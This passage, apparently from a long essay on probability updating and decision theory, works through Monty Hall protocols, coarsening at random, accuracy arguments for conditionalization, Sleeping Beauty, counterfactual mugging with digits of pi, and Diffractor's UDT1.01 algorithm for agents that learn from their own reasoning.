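P(car behind door 1, given that he opens door 3) = (q/3) / ((1 + q)/3) = q/(1 + q)

If he opens door 2 instead, the same calculation gives (1 − q)/(2 − q).

| q | Chance that door 1 is right if door 3 opens | Chance that door 1 is right if door 2 opens | Answer from "no car behind the open door" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
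| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The well-known answer of 1/3 assumes that the host tosses a fair coin when he can choose. If he avoids door 3 whenever he can (q = 0), opening it reveals that the car is behind the other unchosen door. Switching never lowers the contestant's chances in any row, so the difference matters only when switching has a price. Suppose the car is worth $20,000 and the host charges $5,000 for a switch. With q = 1/2, switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, which is worth about $6,667, so the contestant should pay. A contestant who conditions only on "no car behind door 3" thinks a switch is worth nothing and stays.

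The host could follow other rules. If he doesn't know where the car is and happens to reveal a goat, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is 1/2. If he offers a switch only to contestants who have already picked the door with the car, the probability is 1.

### Protocols

All these hosts show the contestant the same goat. They differ in their protocol, the process that determines which evidence an agent receives in each possible state of the world. The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that conditioning on a proposition is legitimate only if a protocol specified in advance that the agent might learn it.

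In *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, Shafer (2021) restates the argument with a tree. The agent starts at the root, and each thing it learns takes it along a branch. With ten yes-or-no observations in a fixed order, the agent can be at any of 1,023 points before the last observation comes in. The same ten observations define about 1.8 × 10^308 propositions, one for every set of complete histories. Almost none of these match a point in the tree. For example, the agent will never learn only that an odd number of the ten answers were "yes". The formula for conditional probability still gives a result for such a proposition, but Shafer holds that the betting arguments for conditionalization, which go back to Abraham de Moivre in the eighteenth century, justify using the formula only at points in the tree.

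Bayesians commonly answer that an agent should condition on everything it has learned, including the fact that it learned it. This handles the Monty Hall problem, since the contestant then conditions on the fact that the host opened door 3. Shafer replies that this answer assumes a protocol. An agent can condition on having learned something only if its prior covers what it might learn and when. He thinks that often nobody can supply a probability model of an agent's whole learning process, and that this becomes obvious once somebody asks for one.

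Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) considers what to do in that case, using a prison version of the puzzle. Art knows that one of three prisoners, Art, Bob or Carl, will be executed and the others released, and he thinks each is equally likely to die. The guard is not allowed to tell Art his fate, but agrees to name one of the other two who will be released. Whichever one the guard names, if Art conditions on that prisoner's release, Art's probability of execution rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Art can work this out before he asks, so by this reasoning his probability should already have been 1/2.

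The arithmetic is the same as in Monty Hall, with Art in the place of door 1. If Art has no idea how the guard would choose between Bob and Carl, he has no value for q, and Shafer concludes that Art cannot make a good Bayesian argument. But Shafer thinks conditioning without a protocol can still be persuasive if there was no systematic bias in the choice of information. The guard's answer fails this condition because he would never name Art. Shafer wanted to state the condition more precisely, but the only obvious way was to describe a random mechanism that selects the information, which would be the protocol the agent lacks.

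### When an agent can ignore the protocol

For an agent that does have a protocol, there is an exact test of whether it can safely leave it out of the calculation. Take two worlds, w and w′, in both of which a report U is true. After the report, the odds between them should be

P(w | report of U) / P(w′ | report of U) = [P(w) / P(w′)] × [P(report of U | w) / P(report of U | w′)]

An agent that conditions on U alone keeps the old odds, P(w)/P(w′). This is correct if the last factor is 1, meaning the report was equally likely in every world where U is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. "Coarsening" means that the process producing the report gives a set of worlds containing the true one, instead of the true world itself.

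In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) show how rarely an agent can ignore the protocol that produced its evidence. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and, if the car is there, the host opens door 3 with probability q. When he opens door 3, the odds of door 1 against door 2 are multiplied by q, so the contestant can ignore the protocol only if q = 1. When he opens door 2, the contestant can ignore it only if q = 0. Since q can't be both, no protocol can be ignored in both cases. This holds for any problem with exactly two possible reports, each of which might arrive, unless the probability that both are true is 0 or 1.

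The condition can hold when there are three possible reports. Suppose the guard may also name Art, and he tosses a coin to decide which of the two prisoners due for release to name. In every world where Carl is released, the guard then names him with probability 1/2. If Art hears "Carl", he can therefore condition on Carl's release and correctly raise his own probability of execution to 1/2. A third of the time he will hear his own name and lower it to 0, so the average remains 1/3. The condition also holds whenever somebody picks a question without regard to the answer and then reports the answer truthfully. The host who doesn't know where the car is does this when he opens a door at random.

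Grünwald and Halpern prove that coarsening at random is guaranteed regardless of the probabilities only when no two possible reports can be true together. If the possible reports also cover every case, they form a partition, a list of propositions of which exactly one is true.

Medical statisticians rely on an assumption called coarsening at random when data are missing. Suppose half the patients in a trial get worse, and one patient misses a check-up. If patients miss check-ups because of bus strikes, the assumption holds and the probability that this patient got worse stays at 1/2. If half of those who got worse stay away, but only a tenth of the others, the assumption fails and the probability is 0.25/0.30, or 5/6. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins showing that an agent cannot test the assumption from the reports alone. In the Monty Hall problem, someone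 who had watched the host open doors 2 and 3 equally often for years, but had never seen where the car was, could not rule out that it was always behind the chosen door. If it was, ignoring how the host decides which door to open would do no harm.

Grünwald and Halpern give two reasons why it can be difficult for an agent to include the protocol in its model. First, the protocol enlarges a model that may already be very large. A description of which of 100 people have a disease allows 2^100 worlds, and the agent would have to add every report it might receive in each of them. Second, the agent may not find out what the protocol needed to contain until the report arrives. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a lost soldier named Judy Benjamin radios her headquarters and hears that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in one particular half of it.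 Before calling, she almost certainly had no list of what headquarters might say, and she could not have known what form the list should take.

If the agent knows the possible reports but not how the sender picks among them, it can look for an answer that performs well however the sender picks. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for such cases. In Monty Hall, suppose the contestant has to state the probability that door 1 is right and loses the square of the error. A contestant who says 1/3 whichever door opens has an expected loss of 2/9 for every value of q, and no other pair of answers guarantees an expected loss that low. But this guarantee covers only hosts who always open a door and always reveal a goat, so the contestant still has to know that the host's protocol belongs to this family.

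### Arguments for planning to conditionalize

Philosophers have given two main arguments for conditionalization as a plan that an agent adopts before the evidence comes in. David Lewis gave one in "Why Conditionalize?", a handout he wrote for a course in 1972 and published in 1999. He argued that anyone with a different plan can be offered a set of bets that they consider fair but that together lose money whatever happens.

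For example, suppose the photographer from the first section gives a good forecast a probability of 1/2, and fine weather a probability of 0.8 given a good forecast, but plans to give fine weather a probability of 0.6 after hearing one. Before the forecast, a bookmaker sells him a ticket for $8 that pays $10 if the weather is fine, with a refund if the forecast is bad. The bookmaker also offers him an even bet of $1 that the forecast will be good. The photographer considers both fair. If the forecast is good, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for $6, which the photographer now considers fair. He has lost $2 on the ticket and won $1 on the forecast. If the forecast is bad, he gets his $8 back but loses the $1 bet. He ends up a dollar poorer in both cases. If he had planned to conditionalize, he would have asked $8 for the ticket, and the bookmaker would have had no sure profit.

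The other argument, which Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave in 2006, concerns accuracy instead of money. They score an agent's probabilities by their closeness to the truth, using a measure under which an agent always expects its own probabilities to score better than any alternative. Squared error is one such measure. If the photographer plans to hold 0.8 after a good forecast and 0.2 after a bad one, his expected squared error is 0.16. If he plans to hold 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.20, and if he ignores the forecast, it is 0.25. Greaves and Wallace prove that conditionalizing is always the most accurate plan in expectation. This holds for the same reason that planning and updating agreed earlier, which is that the total is a sum with a separate term for each possible piece of evidence.

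Both arguments require that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition and that the agent know this partition beforehand. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit only because exactly one of the two forecasts will arrive and the photographer will recognize which. The accuracy argument also requires the agent to learn each proposition in the partition exactly when it is true. Otherwise the terms of the sum do not match the cases where the agent adopts each set of probabilities. And it requires the possible states to have the same probabilities whichever plan the agent adopts, which fails in cases like the blackmail problem.

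### When the possible evidence is not a partition

In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield (2017) argues that a perfectly rational agent can expect evidence that doesn't form a partition. Her example is someone about to turn on a radio who might learn that it is raining in Singapore. That proposition could also be true without being what the listener learns.

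Suppose that rain has a probability of 1/2, that the radio works with a probability of 1/2 whatever the weather, and that a working radio reports rain when, and only when, it is raining. If no report comes, the agent learns nothing, not even whether the radio is working. If it conditions only on what it has learned, it keeps its probability of rain at 1/2. But silence is less likely if it is raining. The probability of silence is 3/4, and the probability of rain with a broken radio is 1/4, so the probability of rain given silence is 1/3. A plan to hold 1/2 after silence has an expected squared error of 3/16, compared with 1/6 for a plan to hold 1/3.

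Schoenfield proves that, in general, the most accurate rule for an agent who learns P is to condition on the proposition that it has learned P. This is the same as conditioning on P when the evidence forms a partition and the agent learns only truths, so she counts Greaves and Wallace's result as correct for a restricted range of cases.

A defender of the original rule could say that the listener really learns only about her own experience, such as seeming to hear a report of rain, and that experiences do form a partition. Schoenfield answers that people miss features of their own experience too. A listener may hear a British accent and a pause before the word "Singapore" without noticing either. Small children also seem to learn about the world before they have the concepts to think about their experiences, so it is hard to insist that people only ever learn about their experiences.

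Her own rule restores the partition, because on any occasion the agent learns exactly one strongest proposition. But to use the rule, the agent needs a prior over what it will learn, which is the model of the learning process that Shafer said was often unavailable. The agent also has to be certain of what it has learned, and philosophers disagree about whether that is always possible. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2018) uses "externalist" for those who think an agent can have evidence without having access to the fact that it has it.

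Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, make this point with a clock that has twelve positions and no markings. Someone glances at it, and her best guess about where the hand is pointing is equally likely to be the true position, the one before it or the one after it. A natural description of her evidence is the set of three positions centred on the true one. Each position has a different set, so if she followed Schoenfield's rule exactly, she would always be certain of the true position. But she can't follow it exactly, and if she tries, she will be certain of her best guess, which is wrong two times in three.

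Isaacs and Russell therefore compare plans by what would happen if the agent tried to follow them. If we measure error by summing the squared errors over all twelve positions, someone who never looks and thinks every position equally likely has an error of 11/12. Planning to be certain of the true position has an expected error of 4/3, which is worse than not looking. Planning to divide one's confidence equally among the three positions has an error of 2/3. This is ordinary conditionalization on the set of three, and no plan does better here, even though the sets overlap.

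Conditioning on the evidence is not always best. Suppose you are waiting in a café for a friend, and the next person through the door is equally likely to be your friend or a similar-looking stranger. You always recognize your friend, but half the time you mistake the stranger for your friend and can't tell that you have. One plan is to become certain that it is your friend when it is, and to stay at 1/2 when it isn't. Although this plan seems to follow the evidence, its expected squared error is 5/16, because you also become certain when you mistake the stranger for your friend. Ignoring the person altogether has an expected squared error of only 1/4. The best plan is to assign a probability of 2/3 to its being your friend when it is, and 0 when it isn't, which reduces the error to 1/6. You cannot get from 1/2 to 2/3 by ruling out either possibility, so this plan does not consist of conditioning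 on any proposition about who came in.

One could object that you are really conditioning on hidden evidence, "I guess that it is my friend", and the probabilities do come out as if you were. Isaacs and Russell reply that the guess may be only a device for the calculation, with no corresponding event in your mind that you could have an opinion about. They also describe a case where no such device works. A man's brother, an oboist, has a 90 per cent chance of getting into a conservatory if he wins a competition. The man is too anxious to hold any probability except 0, 1/2 or 1, whatever he aims for. If his brother wins, being certain of admission has a lower expected squared error than a probability of 1/2 (0.1 against 0.25). But a logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood, so by that measure 1/2 is better. His best plan therefore depends on how he measures accuracy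 as well as on what he has seen.

For Isaacs and Russell, a theory of belief may or may not yield evidence as a result, but it does not have to start from evidence. In their simpler models, a partition plays the usual role of evidence only if the agent's beliefs respond perfectly to which member of the partition is true and to nothing else. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, agrees that such a perfect response is unrealistic for actual agents. Richard Jeffrey's rule does not require evidence to be certain, but something must still supply the new probabilities. Demski similarly notes that an ordinary Bayesian's observations come from outside the theory. In Isaacs and Russell's approach, the agent needs a prior about its own mistakes. For example, you can arrive at 2/3 only if you know how often you mistake strangers for your friend.

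### An agent that may wake twice

In all these cases "I learned E" describes a single event, but it may not in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the arrangement, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she then assign to heads?

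Lewis argued for 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing relevant. Elga argued for 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. The answer affects what she should do. Suppose that at each waking she can take a bet that wins her $2 on tails and loses her $3 on heads. If her probability for heads is 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents and refuses, but if it is 1/3, she expects to gain 33 cents and accepts.

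Her answer depends on what she takes herself to have learned. Let each waking carry an irrelevant detail, say the colour of a flower by the bed, with N equally likely values and an independent choice at each waking. Beauty wakes and sees a red flower. If she conditions on the proposition that some waking has a red flower, then

P(some waking has red | heads) = 1/N

P(some waking has red | tails) = 1 − (1 − 1/N)² = (2N − 1)/N²

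and since heads and tails began with equal probabilities,

P(heads | some waking has red) = (1/N) / (1/N + (2N − 1)/N²) = N/(3N − 1)

With one possible colour, this is 1/2. With two colours it is 2/5, with ten it is about 0.345, and it approaches 1/3 as N grows. So the number of colours, which has nothing to do with the coin, moves Beauty from one side of the dispute to the other. It also changes her decision, since she is indifferent to the bet with two colours but accepts it with three.

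This goes wrong in the same way as Art's case. With two colours, red and blue, Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will move to 2/5 whichever she sees. "Some waking has red" and "some waking has blue" each have a probability of 5/8. These add up to more than 1 because both may be true after tails, so the possible evidence is not a partition. Schoenfield's rule assumes a single learning experience in which the agent learns one strongest proposition, but after tails Beauty may learn "red" at one waking and "blue" at the other.

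### Conditioning on everything

The statistician and computer scientist Radford Neal accepts this way of conditioning and applies it to all of an agent's memories and experiences. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he proposes that the agent should condition on all of these but leave out indexical information, which is information about who, where or when one is. So Beauty conditions on the proposition that somebody has exactly these experiences, and not on the proposition that she is that person or that she is having them now.

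A real waking contains far more than the colour of a flower. A fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and Beauty's heart rate and train of thought will differ between the two days. With so many possible details, the formula gives a probability so close to 1/3 that nobody could measure the difference.

Neal uses a more ordinary example to show that an agent can go wrong by conditioning on only part of what it knows. You are one of an unknown number of subjects in an experiment, with every number from 1 to 20 equally likely beforehand. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject recorded this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects is 0.069. If you also condition on your age, hair colour, taste in music and opinion of rice pudding, it rises to 20/210, or 0.095. You get the same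 figure if you condition on the indexical fact that the experimenters recruited you.

To support the answer of 1/3, Neal describes a case without memory loss. A sailor regularly visits two ports, and in each there is a woman who wants a child with him. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you haven't seen the guidebook either. Your mother was certain to have a child with him after tails but had only a 1/2 chance after heads, so the probability that you are his only child is 1/3. Neal thinks nobody would find this puzzling, and that Beauty's two wakings are related to her on Sunday as the two children are to their father.

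Neal also imagines a Prince who has the same amnesia but is woken on both days however the coin lands. When the Prince wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, his probability for heads should be 1/3, since the chance of finding her awake was 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails. Beauty can talk to him and has the same information, so Neal concludes that she should agree. A defender of 1/2 can reply that they got this information under different protocols, because the Prince might have found Beauty asleep, while she could not have found herself asleep. In the Monty Hall problem, two people can know that the same door hides a goat and rightly draw different conclusions, if one saw the informed host open it and the other opened it at random. However, that difference disappears once they share what they know. Beauty and the Prince have already done so, and a defender of 1/2 has to explain why they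 should still disagree.

Under Neal's rule, Beauty can still foresee her change of mind. On Sunday her probability for heads is 1/2, and she knows that whatever she experiences, it will fall to about 1/3. Neal answers that Sleeping Beauty is not really a problem about updating on new information, a procedure he considers dubious anyway when someone may have lost memories. He thinks Beauty should work out the probability from all the information she has when she wakes, as the sailor's child does, without asking what she used to believe. This is consistent, but it gives up the requirement that ruled out Art's reasoning, and Neal needs to explain when an agent may give it up.

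A different objection concerns wakings that are identical. If N is 1, Neal's rule gives 1/2, but if Beauty tosses a single coin on waking, the answer changes to 2/5 whichever way the coin lands. It seems strange that tossing and looking at one coin should change her answer about another. Neal replies that two wakings with exactly the same experiences are arguably impossible in principle, and that fantastic assumptions often produce spurious paradoxes. For the same reason, he mostly restricts his rule to universes that are unlikely to contain two observers with all the same memories.

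That reply is a good one for people, whose bodies and surroundings never stay exactly the same, but it is much weaker for programs. Two computers can run the same program on the same input and go through identical steps, and a program that receives a single random bit does have an N of 2. Wei Dai's description of an updateless algorithm allows for this.

### Agents without a fixed input channel

AIXI avoids both difficulties because it receives exactly one percept at each step and always registers it correctly, so its possible evidence forms a partition by construction. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an embedded agent has no well-defined input channel. It therefore has to decide for itself where in the world its evidence begins.

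Suppose a program receives a temperature reading of 20 degrees. The program doesn't learn "it is 20 degrees" exactly when that is true, because the sensor may fail. "The sensor sent the number 20" has the same problem, because a faulty cable may change the number on the way. "The memory now holds the number 20" is closer to what the program responds to, but the memory is also part of the world, and other events can write to it. To draw any conclusion about the weather, the program needs a protocol that describes how numbers get into the memory. And if there are several copies of the program, "the memory holds the number 20" may be true of one and false of another. The program can use "some copy holds the number 20" instead, but then its possible pieces of evidence overlap, as Beauty's do.

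An updateless agent can avoid part of this. On Sunday, Beauty can adopt the policy of accepting the $2 bet at every waking. After tails she wins twice, and after heads she loses once, so the policy is worth 0.5 × $4 − 0.5 × $3 = 50 cents, however many colours the flowers come in. She does not need to decide how probable heads will be when she wakes, but she does need to know whether the experimenters will settle every bet she makes. If they settle only Monday's bet, the policy loses 50 cents on average, and nothing in the room when she wakes will show her which arrangement they are using.

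## Results of one's own reasoning as observations

On Sunday, Beauty calculates that accepting every bet is worth 50 cents on average, so she adopts that policy. If the answer had been minus 50 cents, she would have decided to refuse. She has therefore learned something and acted on it, although nobody has told her anything and the coin hasn't landed. Her policy specifies what she will do when she wakes, but not how she should respond to the result of her calculation.

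The same happens to any agent that chooses a policy by comparing several. Its calculations produce information that affects what it does, but it has no policy yet for responding to that information because it is still choosing one. This does no harm in Beauty's case, since her calculation takes a minute and nobody else's behaviour depends on what she would have done if the result had been different. It matters more when the calculation is long, or when someone else's behaviour does depend on how the agent would have responded to a different result.

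### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

An agent can be logically uncertain about the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. The definition of pi determines the digit, and a short program would eventually print it, but nobody has a computer that could finish running it. It seems sensible to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten, even though the digit isn't random and mathematicians have not proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed.

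Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. Its axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that obeyed them perfectly would already know every digit of pi, and conditioning on a digit would not change its beliefs. Uncertainty about a coin is different, because even someone with unlimited computing power might not know how it will land.

Suppose that Omega uses this digit in place of the coin. Omega asks for the $100 if the digit is odd and pays the $1,000, on the same condition as before, if it is even. It then reports that the digit is odd. If the agent had previously given an even digit a probability of p, the policy of paying was worth

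1,000p − 100(1 − p) = 1,100p − 100 dollars

This is $450 when p = 1/2, the same as for the coin, and paying is the better policy whenever p is above 1/11.

However, "previously" is harder to define for the digit than for a coin. For a coin, the ex ante standpoint is the time before the toss. The digit was never undecided, so the ex ante standpoint can only be the time before the agent worked it out. An agent with a faster computer may have worked it out long ago. Its p is close to 0, and it judges refusing to be the better policy. Two agents with the same information about the outside world can therefore disagree about the ex ante best policy because one has thought for longer.

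The agent can also resolve its uncertainty by calculating the digit itself. If it then acts on the result, it will refuse to pay when the digit is odd, and Omega, foreseeing this, will pay nothing when the digit is even. So the agent expects $450 if it commits to paying before it calculates, and nothing if it calculates first.

The most serious difference concerns the branch that didn't happen. The coin could have landed the other way with very little else changed, but if the digit is even, supposing that it is odd leads to a contradiction, from which one can derive both that the agent pays and that it refuses. Yet Omega has to decide what the agent would have done if the digit were odd. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a post that came out of a discussion with Demski, calls such a supposition a counterlogical. Its example is an algorithm that uses the singular value decomposition, a standard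 way of factoring a matrix. It makes no sense to ask what this algorithm would output if matrices had no such decomposition, because too much else about matrices would have to be different.

The difficulty arises only when the position of the digit is fixed. If Omega drew the position in a lottery, "the digit might have been even" could mean that the lottery might have picked another position, which is an ordinary possibility. An updateless agent that knew every digit of pi would then still pay, since about half of the positions have even digits.

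### A prior that contains no mathematics

To treat the pi game like the coin game, an agent needs a prior that leaves the digit open. *Universal Inductors* proposed a candidate. It builds on logical inductors, programs that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them as they compute. A logical inductor normally receives a growing list of proven theorems, but a universal inductor receives none. It is a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits, and a user can let each bit stand for whether some sentence is true. Conditioning it on the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, turns it into a logical inductor for arithmetic, and conditioning it on the theorems of set theory instead gives one for set theory.

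Treating the results of reasoning as observations looked promising because it apparently let an agent plan for theorems as it plans for coin tosses. Every stage of a universal inductor is a proper probability distribution, so the agent can work out at any stage what it would believe given some list of theorems. In the limit, every finite string of bits has a positive probability, so the prior doesn't rule out any finite set of answers.

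One design divided the agent into two parts. The first part printed logical facts. The second, without looking at them, considered every policy that assigned an action to each possible printout and estimated how well things would go if the agent adopted it. The agent then applied the policy with the highest estimate to the actual printout.

This design fails in the pi game because a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory its bits describe, not about the result of a computation. Suppose the inductor has seen the first million binary digits of pi. The rest of the string might continue as pi does, or it might match pi up to the billionth digit and then differ. A short program generates the first string, but a program for the second must also specify where and how it differs from pi. The inductor gives more weight to strings with short programs, so after enough computing it becomes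 nearly certain of distant digits, even if nobody has given it the axioms of arithmetic. The agent then in effect knows the digit that serves as the coin before it makes its plan.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* calculates what such an agent would do when Omega uses a distant binary digit of pi, asks for $1 if the digit is 0, and offers $2 if it is 1. If the agent assigns probability p to the digit being 1, the policy of paying is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. This is $1.97 when p = 0.99 and −$0.97 when p = 0.01. So if the digit is really 1, the agent adopts the policy of paying, which costs it almost nothing in expectation, and if the digit is really 0, it refuses. The post calls this the best outcome, and in money it is. But the agent does well because its prior already contained the answer, so the design has not shown how to plan from ignorance.

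The agent also collects the $2 only if Omega concludes that the agent would have paid on a 0. To find out, Omega might run a copy of the agent in which the digit appears to be 0, but this is hard to arrange. A logical inductor gets its probabilities from a simulated market in which simple programs trade on mathematical claims. Some of these traders calculate pi by well-known methods and some by methods that nobody has invented yet. Others work on encrypted numbers, estimate the digits by random sampling, or check their own working and report an error if a bit has changed. To make the copy believe in the wrong digit consistently, Omega would have to alter all of these calculations, then whatever depends on them, and eventually all of mathematics.

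Omega could settle for altering only the calculations it recognizes. Suppose the digit is really 1, and two agents know this and plan to pay. Most of the first agent's traders calculate pi in ways Omega doesn't recognize, so its altered copy still expects a 1 and pays. Omega alters most of the second agent's traders, so the second agent's altered copy believes the digit is 0 and refuses to pay. Only the first agent receives money, even though both have the same beliefs and plan. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that counterlogical mugging is an unfair problem, because the payment depends on the details of how an agent thinks.

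That seems right for an Omega that predicts by running altered copies. It is less convincing for an opponent who predicts from the agent's record. Someone who had watched the agent make many bets on arithmetic, and had seen whether it paid when it lost, could predict its behaviour in the pi game without describing an impossible world.

### Plannable and unplanned observations

Even if its prior left all of mathematics open, the agent would still have to choose its policy, and in doing so it would learn things the policy didn't cover. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor makes this point in *UDT1.01* (2024), a ten-part sequence on developing a version of updateless decision theory that a computer might run. Diffractor defines an observation as any data that affects an agent's actions, and calls it unplanned if the agent could not, or did not, write a table of responses to it.

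In a standard updateless agent, the plannable observations are the possible histories of sensory input. But the agent also needs many numbers to choose its policy. It may need to know how good it would be to make a sandwich when it is in the kitchen but not hungry, how its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war, or how it usually treats secrets. If these numbers were different, the agent would act differently, so they are observations by Diffractor's definition. Because the policy assigns actions only to histories of sensory input, the agent reacts to these numbers without having planned its reaction.

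If all such numbers belong in the prior, as a defender of updateless decision theory might say, the agent can consult that prior only by doing long calculations, and it doesn't know the results until they finish. The agent could instead run a logical inductor for a while, take its estimates, and fix a policy that it never revises. It would then be updateless about later sensor data but updateful about the state the inductor had reached when the agent stopped it, and an extra hour of running could have produced a different policy.

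### The regress

If the problem is that the table has no rows for the agent's own estimates, the obvious fix is to add them. The simplest case, a single coin toss, shows what happens then.

The agent starts with two situations, heads and tails. To fill in the table, it needs to know how its action in each situation affects the outcome in each, which makes four figures. For simplicity, suppose it rounds each figure to either "helps" or "hurts". There are then 2^4 = 16 possible sets of estimates. If the table also covers the estimates, it needs 2 × 16 = 32 rows, one for each combination of a side of the coin and a set of estimates.

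To fill in the new rows, the agent must estimate how paying in a case where it has concluded that paying helps affects the case where it has concluded that paying hurts. It needs 32 × 32, or 1,024, such estimates, and it can't get any of them from the earlier ones. If the agent rounds these estimates in the same way and plans for them too, the next table has 32 × 2^1024 rows.

| Table covers | Rows | Figures needed to fill it in |
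|---|---|---|
| The coin | 2 | 4 |
| The coin and the first estimates | 32 | 1,024 |
| The coin and both rounds of estimates | about 6 × 10^309 | about 3 × 10^619 |

The size of the tables is only part of the difficulty. However many rounds the agent plans for, filling in the last table requires figures that no table covers. A faster computer would let the agent plan for another round or two, but the last table would still have the same problem.

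A short rule such as "adopt whichever policy has the highest estimated value" can end the regress, because it assigns a response to every possible set of estimates and takes up very little memory. But an agent that follows this rule is updateful about its estimates, because it responds to each set as it arrives and ignores what it would have done with others. It also can't have chosen the rule by comparing the values of different rules, since that comparison would have required its own estimates. At some level the agent has to react to the results of its thinking in a way that it didn't choose by planning. How it should react remains unsettled.

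### How UDT1.01 uses unplanned observations

*UDT1.01* attributes the lack of progress on this problem to the unreasonable demand that the agent do well in every possible environment. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from data, has shown that some sets of possibilities are too rich for any method to learn. For example, to learn an arbitrary yes-or-no property of ten-bit strings, a learner has to see nearly all 1,024 strings. If it knows that the property is the value of one of the ten bits, it can find out which bit from four well-chosen strings. Diffractor therefore assumes that the world has some helpful structure and looks for an algorithm, also called UDT1.01, that makes good use of information it did not plan for.

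The algorithm's setting has two trees. In the contracted tree, each point is a history of observations from the environment, so the points are exactly the plannable observations. After each history, the agent also receives an epistemic state, which is everything its thinking has produced by then. This includes its estimates of how good various actions are, its guesses about its own policy, and its opinions on how its actions in one place affect the probabilities of observations in another. The expanded tree also includes these states. If three epistemic states were possible before a coin toss and three after it, the two branches of the contracted tree would become 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 paths in the expanded tree, nine of them through heads. Real epistemic states contain so many numbers that no agent could write out the expanded tree.

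In the model behind the original updateless theory, every version of the agent knows how each policy changes the probability of each observation. An agent that treats the results of its own reasoning as observations has only its current opinion about these effects, and that opinion changes as it thinks. An earlier self also can't predict exactly what a later self will do. If the agent will pay Omega when its reasoning favours paying, and the earlier self gives this a probability of 0.7, then from the earlier self's point of view the policy is to pay with probability 0.7.

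Diffractor requires the agent never to do worse than it would have done by committing to a plan that uses only plannable information. The agent need not react to its epistemic states in the best possible way. An agent that did worse because it had thought about its decision would have reason to regret being able to think. The photographer could commit to travelling only after a good forecast, which has an expected value of 3.4. If he also studies weather charts, he may miss the best way of reading them, but his expected value shouldn't fall below 3.4.

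A broad policy is a way of reacting to all information, both plannable and unplanned. Suppose that at each history h, the agent draws at random from some mixture of broad policies. The main result is that, given Diffractor's assumptions, replacing a small fraction ε of the mixture at any history h with UDT1.01 does at least as well as replacing the same fraction with any broad policy A. This is true whatever mixtures the agent starts with, so at every history it will see a reason to use more UDT1.01. Diffractor compares this to finding that the best small change to any meal is to add salt, which would make the ideal meal a block of salt.

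A result about small changes at one history at a time doesn't guarantee the best overall plan. Wei Dai's two identical agents do well only if they give different outputs for their different inputs. Suppose they earn 10 if their outputs differ and nothing if they match, and each agent currently chooses by tossing a coin. They earn 5 on average. Changing the probabilities for one input alone leaves the average at 5, because the other agent is still tossing a coin. Raising it to 10 requires changing both together. *UDT1.01* accepts this limitation, since it aims for a good local optimum and sets aside such coordination between branches. In that respect the algorithm is closer to Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory than to his correction.

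UDT1.01 chooses an action by estimating which one would most improve expected utility if the agent took it slightly more often. It adds up several kinds of effects, estimating each from the beliefs of a particular past or present self. For ordinary effects on the future, which Diffractor calls causal, it uses the agent's current beliefs. Retrocausal effects arise when somebody earlier predicted what the agent would do. In Parfit's hitchhiker, Omega drives a stranded traveller out of the desert only if it predicts that the traveller will pay $10,000 on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller has nothing to gain from paying, but the algorithm uses the beliefs of the self in the desert, who thought that rescue depended on paying. Acausal effects are effects on branches that didn't happen, like the $1,000 in counterfactual mugging. For these, the algorithm uses the beliefs of the latest self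 that didn't yet know which branch it would be in. When Omega asks for the $100 in counterfactual mugging, the agent therefore values the $1,000 as it did just before the toss, weighs it against the $100, and pays.

Diffractor chose these selves because each had the latest information available while it could still make a useful commitment. A much earlier self would have preferred to wait and learn more, and a more recent one already knows that the rescue or the coin toss is over. The agent also can't consult its counterpart in the other branch. That counterpart has no power to bind it, and if the branches differ over a digit of pi, there may be no fact about what the counterpart would believe.

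The old estimates are not absolute commitments. If the agent discovers that it needs the $100 for an operation worth more to it than $1,000, the causal effect outweighs the acausal one and the agent refuses. The proof also produced a correction that Diffractor hadn't expected, for cases where making an early commitment itself has an influence that the later self would leave out of its calculation.

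An agent could not feasibly trace each of these effects, but it can estimate how an action would change expected utility as a whole. For example, someone may have good evidence that keeping secrets is generally beneficial without knowing on which occasions it will be. If a past self needs only the overall effect of each future situation on its own prospects, the number of estimates grows roughly like 2^n for n bits, instead of 2^(2n). For ten bits, that is thousands instead of millions. The growth is still exponential. Grouping similar situations would reduce the number much further, but Diffractor knows of no principled way to form the groups.

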